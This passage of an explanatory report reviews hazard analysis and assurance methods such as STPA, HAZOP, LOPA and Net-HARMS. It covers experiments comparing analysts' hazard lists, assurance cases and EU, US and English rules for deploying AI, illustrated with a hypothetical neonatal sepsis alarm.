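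The case is good evidence for involving outsiders, because the city's own staff raised neither the problem of old records nor the doubts about complaints. It is weaker evidence for STPA, since anyone with the assessment and a short list of questions could have noticed that error figures were missing. STPA linked the missing figures to their consequences: faults stay uncorrected, and an ombudsman or civil society organisation that goes to court may have no evidence to bring. It is unclear whether that link justifies the extra work, because nobody tried the short list of questions.

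The loss scenarios are also hypothetical. The researchers did not examine refused claims to see whether any refusals were based on old records. The city has good reason to do so, given the country's childcare benefits scandal. It could recheck a random sample of refusals against current information, which would test the first scenario and produce the error rate that the assessment lacks.

### Four safeguards on a factory vehicle

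The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says British law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. Whittaker's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive’s regulated sectors* summarises a survey that HSE published in 2025, in which companies reported more than 250 current and potential uses of AI that could affect safety, including the control of equipment and process plant.

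With support from the UK's AI Security Institute, HSE has also studied AI in process safety, the prevention of major accidents such as fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. Its statement on AI regulation lists this research but doesn't include results. For 2026/27, HSE plans to investigate "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving mental work to a machine, among people who make safety decisions in high-hazard industries. This is similar to the most important unknown in the ward case, which is how much clinicians rely on the alarm.

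Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, describes a method from HSE's science division that adapts four techniques industrial engineers already use. The method is not official policy. One of the techniques is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each part of a process and asks what would happen. Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and uses the example of a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. By applying "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensors, a team can identify the risk that it mistakes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone.

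Another of the four techniques, layer of protection analysis, starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails. In one example, the vehicle's navigation goes wrong once in ten years because its surroundings no longer match its training data. Four safeguards stand between that error and a collision:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure | What could defeat it |
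|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies and stops the vehicle | 1 in 10 | Training data similar to the navigation system's |
| Remote override | 1 in 10 | A tired or slow operator |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser sensors | 1 in 100 | Less likely to share a fault, since its sensors and algorithm differ |
| Hard-wired stop button | 1 in 10 | Nobody presses it in time |

Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But Chambers warns that analysts cannot assume the safeguards are independent. If the anomaly detector has the same blind spot as the navigation system, it fails whenever it is needed, and the result rises to one in 100,000 years, exactly the target. The worksheet treats the stop button as independent because it does not use the AI software, but both the button and the remote override need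 a person to operate them. If one inattentive operator causes both to fail, the figure becomes one in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

Chambers describes the case study as practical evidence for the method. The vehicle is only a concept, so the case study shows only that engineers can fill in the worksheets for an AI system. This matters in an industry where engineers already know these worksheets. Most of the AI hazards identified came from data and algorithms, but this result is less informative because the assessment left out hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software.

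### Advice for nuclear sites

HAZOP looks for deviations from what a system is meant to do, so it depends on knowing the intended behaviour. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, identifies this as a central difficulty. Machine learning developers seldom specify the behaviour they expect, and the reasoning behind an output is opaque. This makes hazard analysis very difficult, and testing can only partly compensate.

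Adelard first analyses what it calls the AI-modulated system, meaning the AI together with the people and equipment around it, and then the AI component. People can often specify what the larger system must do even when they cannot specify what the AI model must do. For instance, a plant might require that a robot never enters a certain area, and enforce this with a barrier that works regardless of the robot's software. Adelard also warns that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge, which is a demanding job to rely on as a safeguard.

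The report mostly covers AI models that stop learning before installation. If a model kept learning, the site operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. These are expert judgements about a class of technology, and the report does not test them on an operating plant. Adelard had earlier helped write example safety cases for a regulatory "sandbox", where regulators and companies explore a technology together before anyone seeks approval for it.

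### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

A recent tool for hydrogen-fuelled ships follows similar advice and includes a trained AI system. When a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, leaked gas can build up in the enclosed space where the tank connects. Hydrogen becomes flammable at 4% in air, and an automatic emergency shutdown stops the transfer at that level. Sensors show operators only the current concentration. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) adds a forecast, so that operators can act before a shutdown becomes necessary.

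The tool uses two AI models. The first estimates the size of the gas leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. The second uses that estimate to predict how the gas will spread, including to places without sensors, and gives a confidence level at each point. The AI system is separate from the emergency shutdown, which relies on conventional logic, so a fault in the AI cannot disable the shutdown. Other software checks the incoming data and warns the operator if the AI models behave unusually.

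No open data existed for a ship's tank space, so Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the tool on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long and open at one end. The average error in predicted concentration was about 1.8 percentage points, which they describe as approaching the sensors' precision of ±1 point. The error looks larger compared with the flammability limit. If the tool predicts 3%, an error of that size could mean a true concentration of 1.2%, which is safe, or 4.8%, which can ignite. The average covers concentrations of up to about 31%, so errors near the limit may be smaller. An average for concentrations near the limit would be more useful to an operator.

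The separate shutdown limits the damage from a bad forecast, but the operator still relies on the forecast. If the prediction is falsely low, the operator could wait when the sensor readings alone would have prompted them to act, and the ship would then depend on its last safeguard. Flehmig and colleagues suggest STPA for designing such systems, and here it would lead an analyst to an entry such as "the operator takes no preventive action while hydrogen is accumulating". Measuring how often that happens would require observing operators during a simulated leak and comparing their reactions with and without the forecast.

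## Experiments on whether analysts find the right hazards

A few experiments supply the independent list of hazards that case studies usually lack. Experts analyse a system and agree on a list of its hazards, called the *benchmark analysis*. Other people then analyse the same system, and researchers measure how closely each person's list matches the benchmark.

### Scoring a list of hazards

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise. Researchers assemble a pool of candidate risks, only some of which are in the benchmark, and sort each candidate into one of four groups:

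| | In the benchmark | Not in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst lists it | Hit | False alarm |
| Analyst leaves it out | Miss | Correct rejection |

Suppose the pool for a hospital alarm holds 200 candidate hazards, and the benchmark contains 40 of them. An analyst lists 30 from the pool, of which 20 are in the benchmark. That makes 20 hits, 20 misses, 10 false alarms and 150 correct rejections. The hit rate is 20 out of 40, or 0.50, and the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 160, or about 0.06.

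A hit rate means little by itself, since an analyst who listed all 200 candidates would score a perfect 1. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids the problem by using all four counts:

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

Here H is the number of hits, C correct rejections, F false alarms and M misses. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the benchmark, 0 is what guessing would produce on average, and −1 means complete disagreement. This analyst's coefficient is 2,800 / 5,713, or about 0.49. Someone who picked 30 candidates at random would expect 6 hits and 24 false alarms, which gives a coefficient of 0.

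The formula gives the same result if you swap F and M, so it weights false alarms and misses equally, though a hospital probably would not. Suppose a second analyst lists 80 risks and 30 of them match. The hit rate rises to 0.75, but the 50 false alarms lower the coefficient to 0.36. The hospital might still prefer the second list, because reviewing 40 extra false alarms takes an afternoon or two and the ten extra hazards could include a fatal one.

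The coefficient also depends on the size of the pool, and there is no natural count of the hazards that an analyst rightly left out. The first analyst's list would score 0.36 with a pool of 100 candidates and 0.56 with a pool of 1,000. Scores from experiments with different pools are therefore hard to compare.

### STPA, FMEA and fault trees in Stuttgart

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) is the most direct comparison of STPA with older methods, although it did not use a benchmark. Three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warnings. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time, so that a strong group or an easy system could not favour one technique throughout.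 The groups had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to apply it, and then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA took 23% longer than groups using FMEA, but their share of the requirements was 36% larger, so the extra time explains only part of STPA's lead. The differences in the first column were statistically significant, although each average comes from only three group results. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

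"All requirements" here means everything the students reported with any of the three techniques. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which would happen if no two techniques produced the same requirement, or if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates twice. Either way, the figures measure how much each technique contributed to the combined output, but not how many requirements all three missed or how many listed requirements were unnecessary. A technique that encouraged students to write more would score higher even if the extra entries were poor.

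Two comparisons by researchers who did the analyses themselves had different results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's recommended process left out, especially those involving software and people. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, concluded that the two methods gave similar results for a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Neither comparison is neutral, because Leveson invented STPA, and Sulaman had already led an STPA analysis of the car system when the team applied FMEA to it. Ideas from that first analysis could have carried over to the second.

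### Three systems methods against a benchmark

A stricter test scored STPA and two other systems methods against a benchmark. One was the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL), in which analysts map the links between tasks, people and information and ask what happens when a link breaks. The other was the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), in which analysts look for risks in individual tasks and then *emergent* risks, which arise when risks in different parts of a system interact.

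Participants applied the methods on two occasions, so the researchers could measure both reliability (whether the same person produces the same list twice) and validity (whether the list agrees with the benchmark). Both were weak to moderate for all three methods. STPA produced the longest lists, but the methods did not differ significantly in reliability or validity. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so the methods may not be equally good, but the result weakens the case for judging a method by the number of hazards it finds, as the Stuttgart experiment did.

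Low reliability means that a single analysis can miss hazards the same analyst would find on a second attempt. Suppose an analyst finds 20 of the 40 benchmark hazards in one session and 20 in another a month later, but only 12 are the same. The two sessions together have found 28, and a hospital that stopped after the first would miss the eight found only in the second.

STPA did better in a later comparison. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared STPA, Net-HARMS, EAST-BL and FRAM on an imaginary workplace where tasks such as heavy lifting can injure people. STPA had the highest hit rate, the highest Matthews coefficient and the second-lowest false-alarm rate.

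However, each method had only one analyst. The person who used STPA may have been the best of the four, or have known more about manual work, so we can't tell from the scores whether the analyst or the method made the difference. If the same person can produce noticeably different lists on two occasions, four people's lists will differ even when they all use the same method. The ranking is therefore a weak reason for a company to change methods, though it does justify a larger experiment.

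A larger experiment would have several analysts apply each method independently. Diemert and Weber describe this test in their work on software that modifies itself, but did not run it. They expect results to vary because analysts see a system differently and so draw different control structures, on which all the later steps of STPA depend. When they derived the control structure in fixed steps, they had to return to their source documents to confirm details, and they think such steps would make different analysts' results more alike. This is plausible, but it is based on two people's experience with their own procedure.

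### Several analysts, one list

The finding with the clearest practical use is that analysts using Net-HARMS do better when they pool their lists of risks. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared the lists of two groups of participants with an expert benchmark. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but pooling each group's lists improved validity significantly, to a level the researchers describe as high. Dallat (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *More than People, Equipment and Environment*, the thesis that introduced the method for outdoor activities such as camping and rafting. In tests with people who run such activities and with researchers, using several analysts was central to finding the largest number of credible risks.

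Some of that improvement is simple arithmetic. Suppose each analyst finds half of the 40 benchmark hazards and raises 10 false alarms, and that one analyst's list tells us nothing about what is on another's. Merging their lists would on average give:

| Analysts | Hits (of 40) | False alarms (of 160) | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 35 | 28 | 0.60 |
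| 5 | 39 | 44 | 0.56 |

The second analyst finds ten hazards that the first missed. The fourth and fifth together find about four more, but they also add 16 false alarms, and the coefficient starts to fall. Four more hazards may well be worth the trouble if the system could kill someone, but two analysts are probably enough for a tool that books meeting rooms.

These figures assume that analysts have different blind spots. At the other extreme, analysts with the same training would all find the same half of the hazards and miss the rest. Five of them would still find only 20 hazards, but their false alarms would add up, and the coefficient would drop to 0.19. Five developers of the sepsis alarm might come close to this case. A developer, a night nurse and a laboratory technician would probably find more hazards together, even if each was a weaker analyst.

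An organisation should therefore ask several people with different jobs to write their lists separately, and merge the lists afterwards. If they begin with a joint meeting, the first few suggestions may steer everyone towards the same hazards. Whoever merges the lists has to remove duplicates and check the entries, preferably without a vote. In the Dutch welfare study, a majority vote could have removed the point about out-of-date records, which only one participant raised.

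### When the benchmark is wrong

Every score so far depends on the benchmark being correct, but a benchmark is itself a hazard analysis, with the same weaknesses these experiments measure. For the Net-HARMS study, the first two authors wrote the benchmark and other experts reviewed it. Dallat had also developed the method, so participants may have scored well partly because they thought like its developer.

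Dallat and colleagues also asked experts to examine the participants' false alarms, and some looked like credible risks. The benchmark had apparently missed these risks, so participants had lost marks for finding them. If 5 of the first analyst's 10 false alarms in the earlier example were real hazards, the benchmark should have contained 45 hazards, and the analyst would have found 25 of them. The coefficient would rise from 0.49 to 0.61 without any change to the analyst's list.

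In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) show how much competent groups can disagree. They ran two workshops on the same day about a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong, and listed 61.

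Only 16 of the 72 FMEA risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and another 14 had a partial match. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most severe and wanted to analyse further, none had a full match and seven had no match. One of the 12 was that staff might not understand the limits of the clinic's decision-support algorithm, a risk that the SWIFT group identified only in part.

Even deciding what counts as a match took judgement. When two of the researchers compared the lists independently, their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, they had to decide whether "unaware of patient transport needs" is the same risk as failing to notice a patient's special requirements, and they settled on a partial match. In a benchmark experiment, a strict marker would count that entry as both a miss and a false alarm, while a generous one would count it as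 a hit.

If partial matches count as half, the FMEA workshop found 37% of the SWIFT risks and the SWIFT workshop found 32% of the FMEA risks. Either group would therefore score poorly if the other's list were the benchmark. The FMEA group had three times as long, so its list is a somewhat better candidate for the benchmark, but it still lacked most of the risks the SWIFT group found.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking how many marked fish are in the next. If FMEA found 37% of all the risks, as it did of those on the SWIFT list, its 72 risks imply a total of about 195. With a correction for small numbers, Potts and colleagues estimate 190. The workshops listed about 110 different risks between them, so roughly 80 would remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes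 that every risk is equally easy to find. But obvious risks are more likely to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

Both workshops left out some important risks. Earlier investigations of incidents at the service had identified poor communication with other healthcare providers, particularly family doctors, as a key problem. It was largely absent from both lists because the task diagram covered only work that the service controlled. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. A benchmark based on the same diagram would probably have omitted the same risks, so it would not have penalized analysts for missing them.

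Real events would make a more independent benchmark. Researchers compared a FRAM analysis with drivers' behaviour in a simulator and found that its ability to predict that behaviour was limited. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Google, as quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the findings "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had been done earlier. That is closer to what an organisation wants to know than whether the analysis agrees with experts. But engineers who know about past incidents may find their causes more easily, and a count of preventable incidents does not include false alarms. The fairest test would be to seal the analysis before operation begins and compare it with the incidents that follow.

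### What participants think of a method

Asking people whether a hazard analysis was useful is much easier than finding out whether it was right. In the warfarin study, nine of the ten participants believed their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care. The poor overlap and the missing communication problem suggest their confidence was misplaced.

This limits what can be learned from a larger trial in the mining industry, where companies are introducing driverless trucks and remotely controlled plants. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried four methods: STPA; a version of FMEA; a traditional hazard identification exercise; and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), which examines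 how operators make decisions. They then rated each method's effectiveness from 1 to 5.

The average scores were close, at 3.70 for FMEA, 3.83 for STPA and 3.96 for SAfER. SAfER scored highest even though no workshop produced a complete SAfER analysis. STPA scored lowest for ease of learning, at 3.25, though participants liked building the control diagram together and one said it helped to align the team. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no method is effective alone and suggest combining parts of several. Participants found the methods useful for different purposes, which supports combining them in practice, but the workshops did not test whether a combination finds more of the hazards that matter.

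### Method or user?

A poor result may reflect how analysts used a method. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the expected results. They compared the work with an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. The project had fully met none of 70 items in the standard. It had mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57, and the other two did not apply. The team was talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but it had no formal training, experienced facilitator or implementation plan.

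Thomas and Young note that the team could not have followed the standard because it did not exist until 2025. They blame the way the team carried out the analysis and see no evidence that STPA itself failed. The audit supports their criticism of the team's analysis, but it cannot show that a trained team would have succeeded. Both men also have a stake in STPA, since Thomas helped to develop it and Young created a version of it for security. Supporters of any method can explain away its failures as misuse unless they define correct use in advance. The standard now provides such a definition, so researchers could check each analysis for compliance before they score its hazards.

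The Stuttgart students had two hours of teaching per technique, whereas Thomas and Young recommend two to five days, followed by a first project with a facilitator. The students' results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a hospital might get if it gave its staff a manual. They are weaker evidence of what specialists could do, since professional experience might widen or close the gap between methods.

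### Few tests on AI systems

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored human analysts' hazard lists for an AI system against an independent benchmark. The test of ThreatFinderAI came close by scoring beginners against an expert list, but it reported no false-alarm rate. Much of the recent experimental work, including that of Kaya and colleagues, has instead tested language models as analysts.

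*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new AI product with 2,034 past AI incidents and shows the most relevant ones, with scenarios of how similar incidents could happen again. Twenty-one people familiar with AI used it to assess a product. Their diagrams and spoken explanations suggested that they considered a broader range of risks with the tool and cited incidents more often to justify their judgements. They also pointed out things the tool had ignored, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

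The numerical results are only about the tool's choice of incidents. A language model judged its recommendations better than those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons. After Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on the participants' comments, the figure was 91.4%, but the criteria for judging also drew on those comments. The researchers checked a sample of the original judgements against people's. They did not measure whether participants found more of a product's real hazards, which considering more risks does not guarantee.

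Other recent work applies hazard analysis to AI without testing how well it performs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts have only recently begun to use STPA on the most advanced AI systems. One of its example hazards leads to a requirement that safeguards keep pace with an AI model's actual abilities. Thomas and Young report that the US Air Force took one to two weeks to train a team and apply STPA before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI. This is good evidence that the method can fit a tight schedule, but it does not show how many hazards the team missed.

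Few studies compare hazard analysis methods, even in fields that use them routinely. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used only one method.

Some results from other fields probably carry over to AI. Pooling analysts' findings helps because people miss different hazards, and there is little reason to expect analysts of AI to have fewer blind spots than people assessing a rafting trip. The ranking of methods is less likely to transfer. STPA's performance on train doors or heavy lifting is weak evidence of how it would perform on an AI system with no fixed purpose, for which even drawing the control structure is difficult. The experts' list of hazards would also be a weaker benchmark, because experts have less experience with such systems and retraining the AI model could add hazards after they wrote it.

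The sepsis alarm would be a good subject for a first experiment. Before a ward begins to use it, several teams could each list its hazards. Some teams would include a nurse, and some would use STPA while others used only a short checklist. Researchers would seal the lists and later compare them with the problems that staff report. One ward would see too few infections, so several hospitals would have to install the same alarm and agree on what to record.

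## How risk models enter the decision to deploy

Before a hospital turns on a sepsis alarm, someone has to decide whether the risks its analysts found are acceptable. In safety-critical industries, that person often relies on an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to address the hazards identified in the risk model. Several laws and official standards call for this kind of work before an organisation uses AI, although the European Union has postponed the main duties it imposes to 2027 and 2028.

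### One missed alarm, from pathway to approval

Each pathway in the risk model should lead to at least one safety requirement. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against confusing such requirements with a description of what the system is meant to do. A self-driving car, for example, has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner sharply. A car could reach the correct lane and still cause a crash. Similarly, an alarm that sounds whenever an infant's score is high works as intended, but it can still miss an infection if the score comes from stale data.

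The slipped oxygen probe example illustrates the whole process. The figures are invented and build on the earlier case, in which 10% of infections had stale data and the ward missed 24.8% of all infections.

| Step | For the slipped probe |
|---|---|
| Pathway | The probe slips, the software reuses the last good reading, no alarm sounds and the physician takes the silence as reassurance |
| Requirement | After ten minutes without a valid reading, the screen shows "no score" and the software notifies a nurse, then a second member of staff |
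| Test | Forty drills with an unplugged probe, on day and night shifts |
| Evidence | The message appeared every time, and staff restored the signal in time in 32 drills |
| Remaining risk | Stale data affect 2% of infections instead of 10%, and the ward misses 22.6% |
| Tolerance | The ward must miss no more than 25% |

The ward passes with 2.4 percentage points to spare. If staff had restored the signal in only half of the drills, the ward would miss 23.4% of infections and still pass. The result depends far more on the assumption that clinicians miss half of the infections that trigger no alert. If the true share is above about 58%, the ward fails. The ward reviewed ten such infections and then estimated the share at 65%, which would make it miss 27.3% of all infections and fail.

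An approver who saw only the drill results would not know this. If the approver also saw the risk model, they could allow the alarm on a few beds, require staff to keep examining infants who trigger no alert, and set a date for counting missed infections. Waiting for better evidence would also be defensible.

### Choosing a tolerance

If the ward missed 27.3% of infections, it would exceed its 25% limit but still do better than the 30% it missed without the alarm. The hospital therefore needs a reason for choosing 25%. One reason might be that the alarm also causes needless antibiotic treatment and takes up nurses' time, so it has to do clearly better than current care to be worth installing. The hospital should set the limit before it sees the results, when nobody knows which figure would let the project go ahead.

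A tolerance can be absolute or relative to what people use now. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite system for detecting wildfires that has both kinds. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, and raise no more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A fire that the satellite never captures does not count against the 95%, just as an infection with stale data does not count against a detection rate measured on good data. A separate requirement to inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting partly covers these uncaptured fires.

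An average can also hide who bears the risk. In the earlier Bayesian network, the ward missed more than twice as large a share of infections on short-staffed shifts as on other shifts. To protect infants on short-staffed shifts, a hospital needs a limit for those shifts as well as for the whole ward.

Meeting the limit is not always enough. Without the "no score" message, the ward's 24.8% would still have passed, but by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. The message is also easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

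### How an assurance case fits together

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases, the best-known type of assurance case, in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and companies had to show how they would meet them. Habli and colleagues extend this approach to AI with the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which divides the case into linked parts:

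| Part | What it has to show | For the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on those affected | Infants on short-staffed nights do not carry most of the risk |
| AI system | The system is safe enough both inside and outside its intended operating conditions | Staff learn about missing data and can respond |
| Purpose-specific AI model | The data, training and tests support the performance that the system needs | The AI model detects enough infections in infants of the ages this ward treats |
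| General-purpose AI model | Safeguards control the risks of the model's broader abilities | Needed only if, say, a language model explains the alarms |

Within each part, broad claims rest on narrower ones, which are supported by evidence such as a test report. A diagram shows these connections, so a reviewer who doubts the drill results can see which claims depend on them. Claims in different parts are also connected. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical danger is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for this during training, and the case should link that technical step to the clinical danger.

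*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes a US Department of Defense framework that concentrates on the approval process. Every assurance case supports the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. In the first phase, developers define narrower claims and decide what evidence they need and who will review it. In the second, they test and improve the system until the designated people accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, they reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. A system that fails reassessment can return to an earlier phase.

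One aim is to catch dangers that separate reviews would each miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both might approve the robot even though an attacker could make it move dangerously by feeding its sensors misleading data. A single case covering both reviews makes this danger easier to notice, if someone has thought of the attack.

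The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or a method for assessing risk. This flexibility suits a department that buys both logistics software and autonomous vehicles, but two programmes could follow every step and still accept very different risks.

### Why the case needs a separate search for hazards

People who build an assurance case start with the claim that a system is safe enough and gather support for it, whereas hazard analysts start by looking for ways the system could cause harm. If the analysts never thought of the slipped probe, the assurance case can still show convincingly that the hospital has controlled every hazard on its list, but the list will be missing that one.

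The BIG argument addresses this openly by attaching a separate "confidence argument" to the list of hazardous scenarios, which explains how people generated, reviewed and updated them. For the sepsis alarm, the confidence argument could describe how a developer, a night nurse and a laboratory technician made separate lists and what each added. That would be better evidence than a statement that the team held a workshop, but as the warfarin workshops showed, it still could not prove that the list was complete.

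McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, tried to write one assurance case for an autonomous ferry, but the argument had too many parts and dependencies, and some of the companies involved did not want to share their details. They instead wrote a "contract" for each component, which lists its assumptions about everything around it and the guarantees it provides in return. The motion planner's contract, for example, includes the assumption that the planner receives data on all obstacles, and another component's contract includes a guarantee to supply that data.

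An analyst then asks whether a guarantee could fail even if all of its assumptions hold, and whether one component could meet its guarantee while another component's assumption that relies on it is false. The second question exposes the slipped probe. The data software guarantees a reading every few seconds, and the AI model assumes that each reading is current. When the software repeats an old reading, it still meets its guarantee, but the AI model's assumption is false.

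These questions cover only the components and people that someone has included. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore say the risk assessment also needs a description of who or what can act, such as an STPA control structure, because failures that arise from interactions would otherwise be very hard to find.

### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the "provider" of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

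| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A sepsis alarm sold as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date. By August 2027, the European Commission also has to specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be reduced.

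*Article 9* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out the developer's main duty. Developers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The risk that remains, both for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no figure for acceptable risk. It covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

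The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out, and check that any input data they control suit the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates certain serious risks.

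Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of AI in credit scoring and insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. This description is close to a list of risk pathways, but the article does not require estimates of likelihood or a limit on the remaining risk.

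The assessment covers most Annex III uses, so a city that used AI to decide welfare claims would have to carry one out. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A hospital with a sepsis alarm could therefore comply with the AI Act without writing down how a short-staffed night might lead to a missed infection, even though the hospital controls staffing and the developer can only warn about it in the instructions.

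### American agencies and English hospitals

A memo from the US Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to adopt minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. The memo is dated 3 April 2025 and applies mainly to government, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy. A private hospital would therefore fall outside it. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that when agencies use AI in patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, it is presumed to be high-impact.

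US federal agencies must follow seven minimum practices when they use AI. The first two are testing and an impact assessment, both before deployment, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does Not What It Says*. Others concern monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must have the practices in place before they use AI, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026), which traces these rules and the Biden administration's to the same decade of advocacy. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance. They must also publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

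England's health service divides the work more explicitly, with one clinical risk management standard for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). In the 2018 versions, both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm receives the manufacturer's safety case and then has to produce its own. The standards predate most AI in hospitals, but DCB0160 makes the deploying organisation responsible for the staffing hazard, which the AI Act does not clearly assign to anyone.

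### What only the deployer can complete

Neither side can finish the risk model for the sepsis alarm alone:

| Part of the risk model | What the developer can supply | What only the hospital can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The readings that the AI model needs, and what it does without them | How often probes slip on this ward |
| Detection | Accuracy in earlier tests, and groups for which it was poor | The ages and illnesses of its own patients |
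| Reliance | The intended use, and training for staff | How often its clinicians miss infections that trigger no alert |
| Response | The number of alarms to expect | Who answers them at night, and what else that person is doing |
| Tolerance | The remaining risk of the product in its intended use | Whether that risk is acceptable compared with current care |

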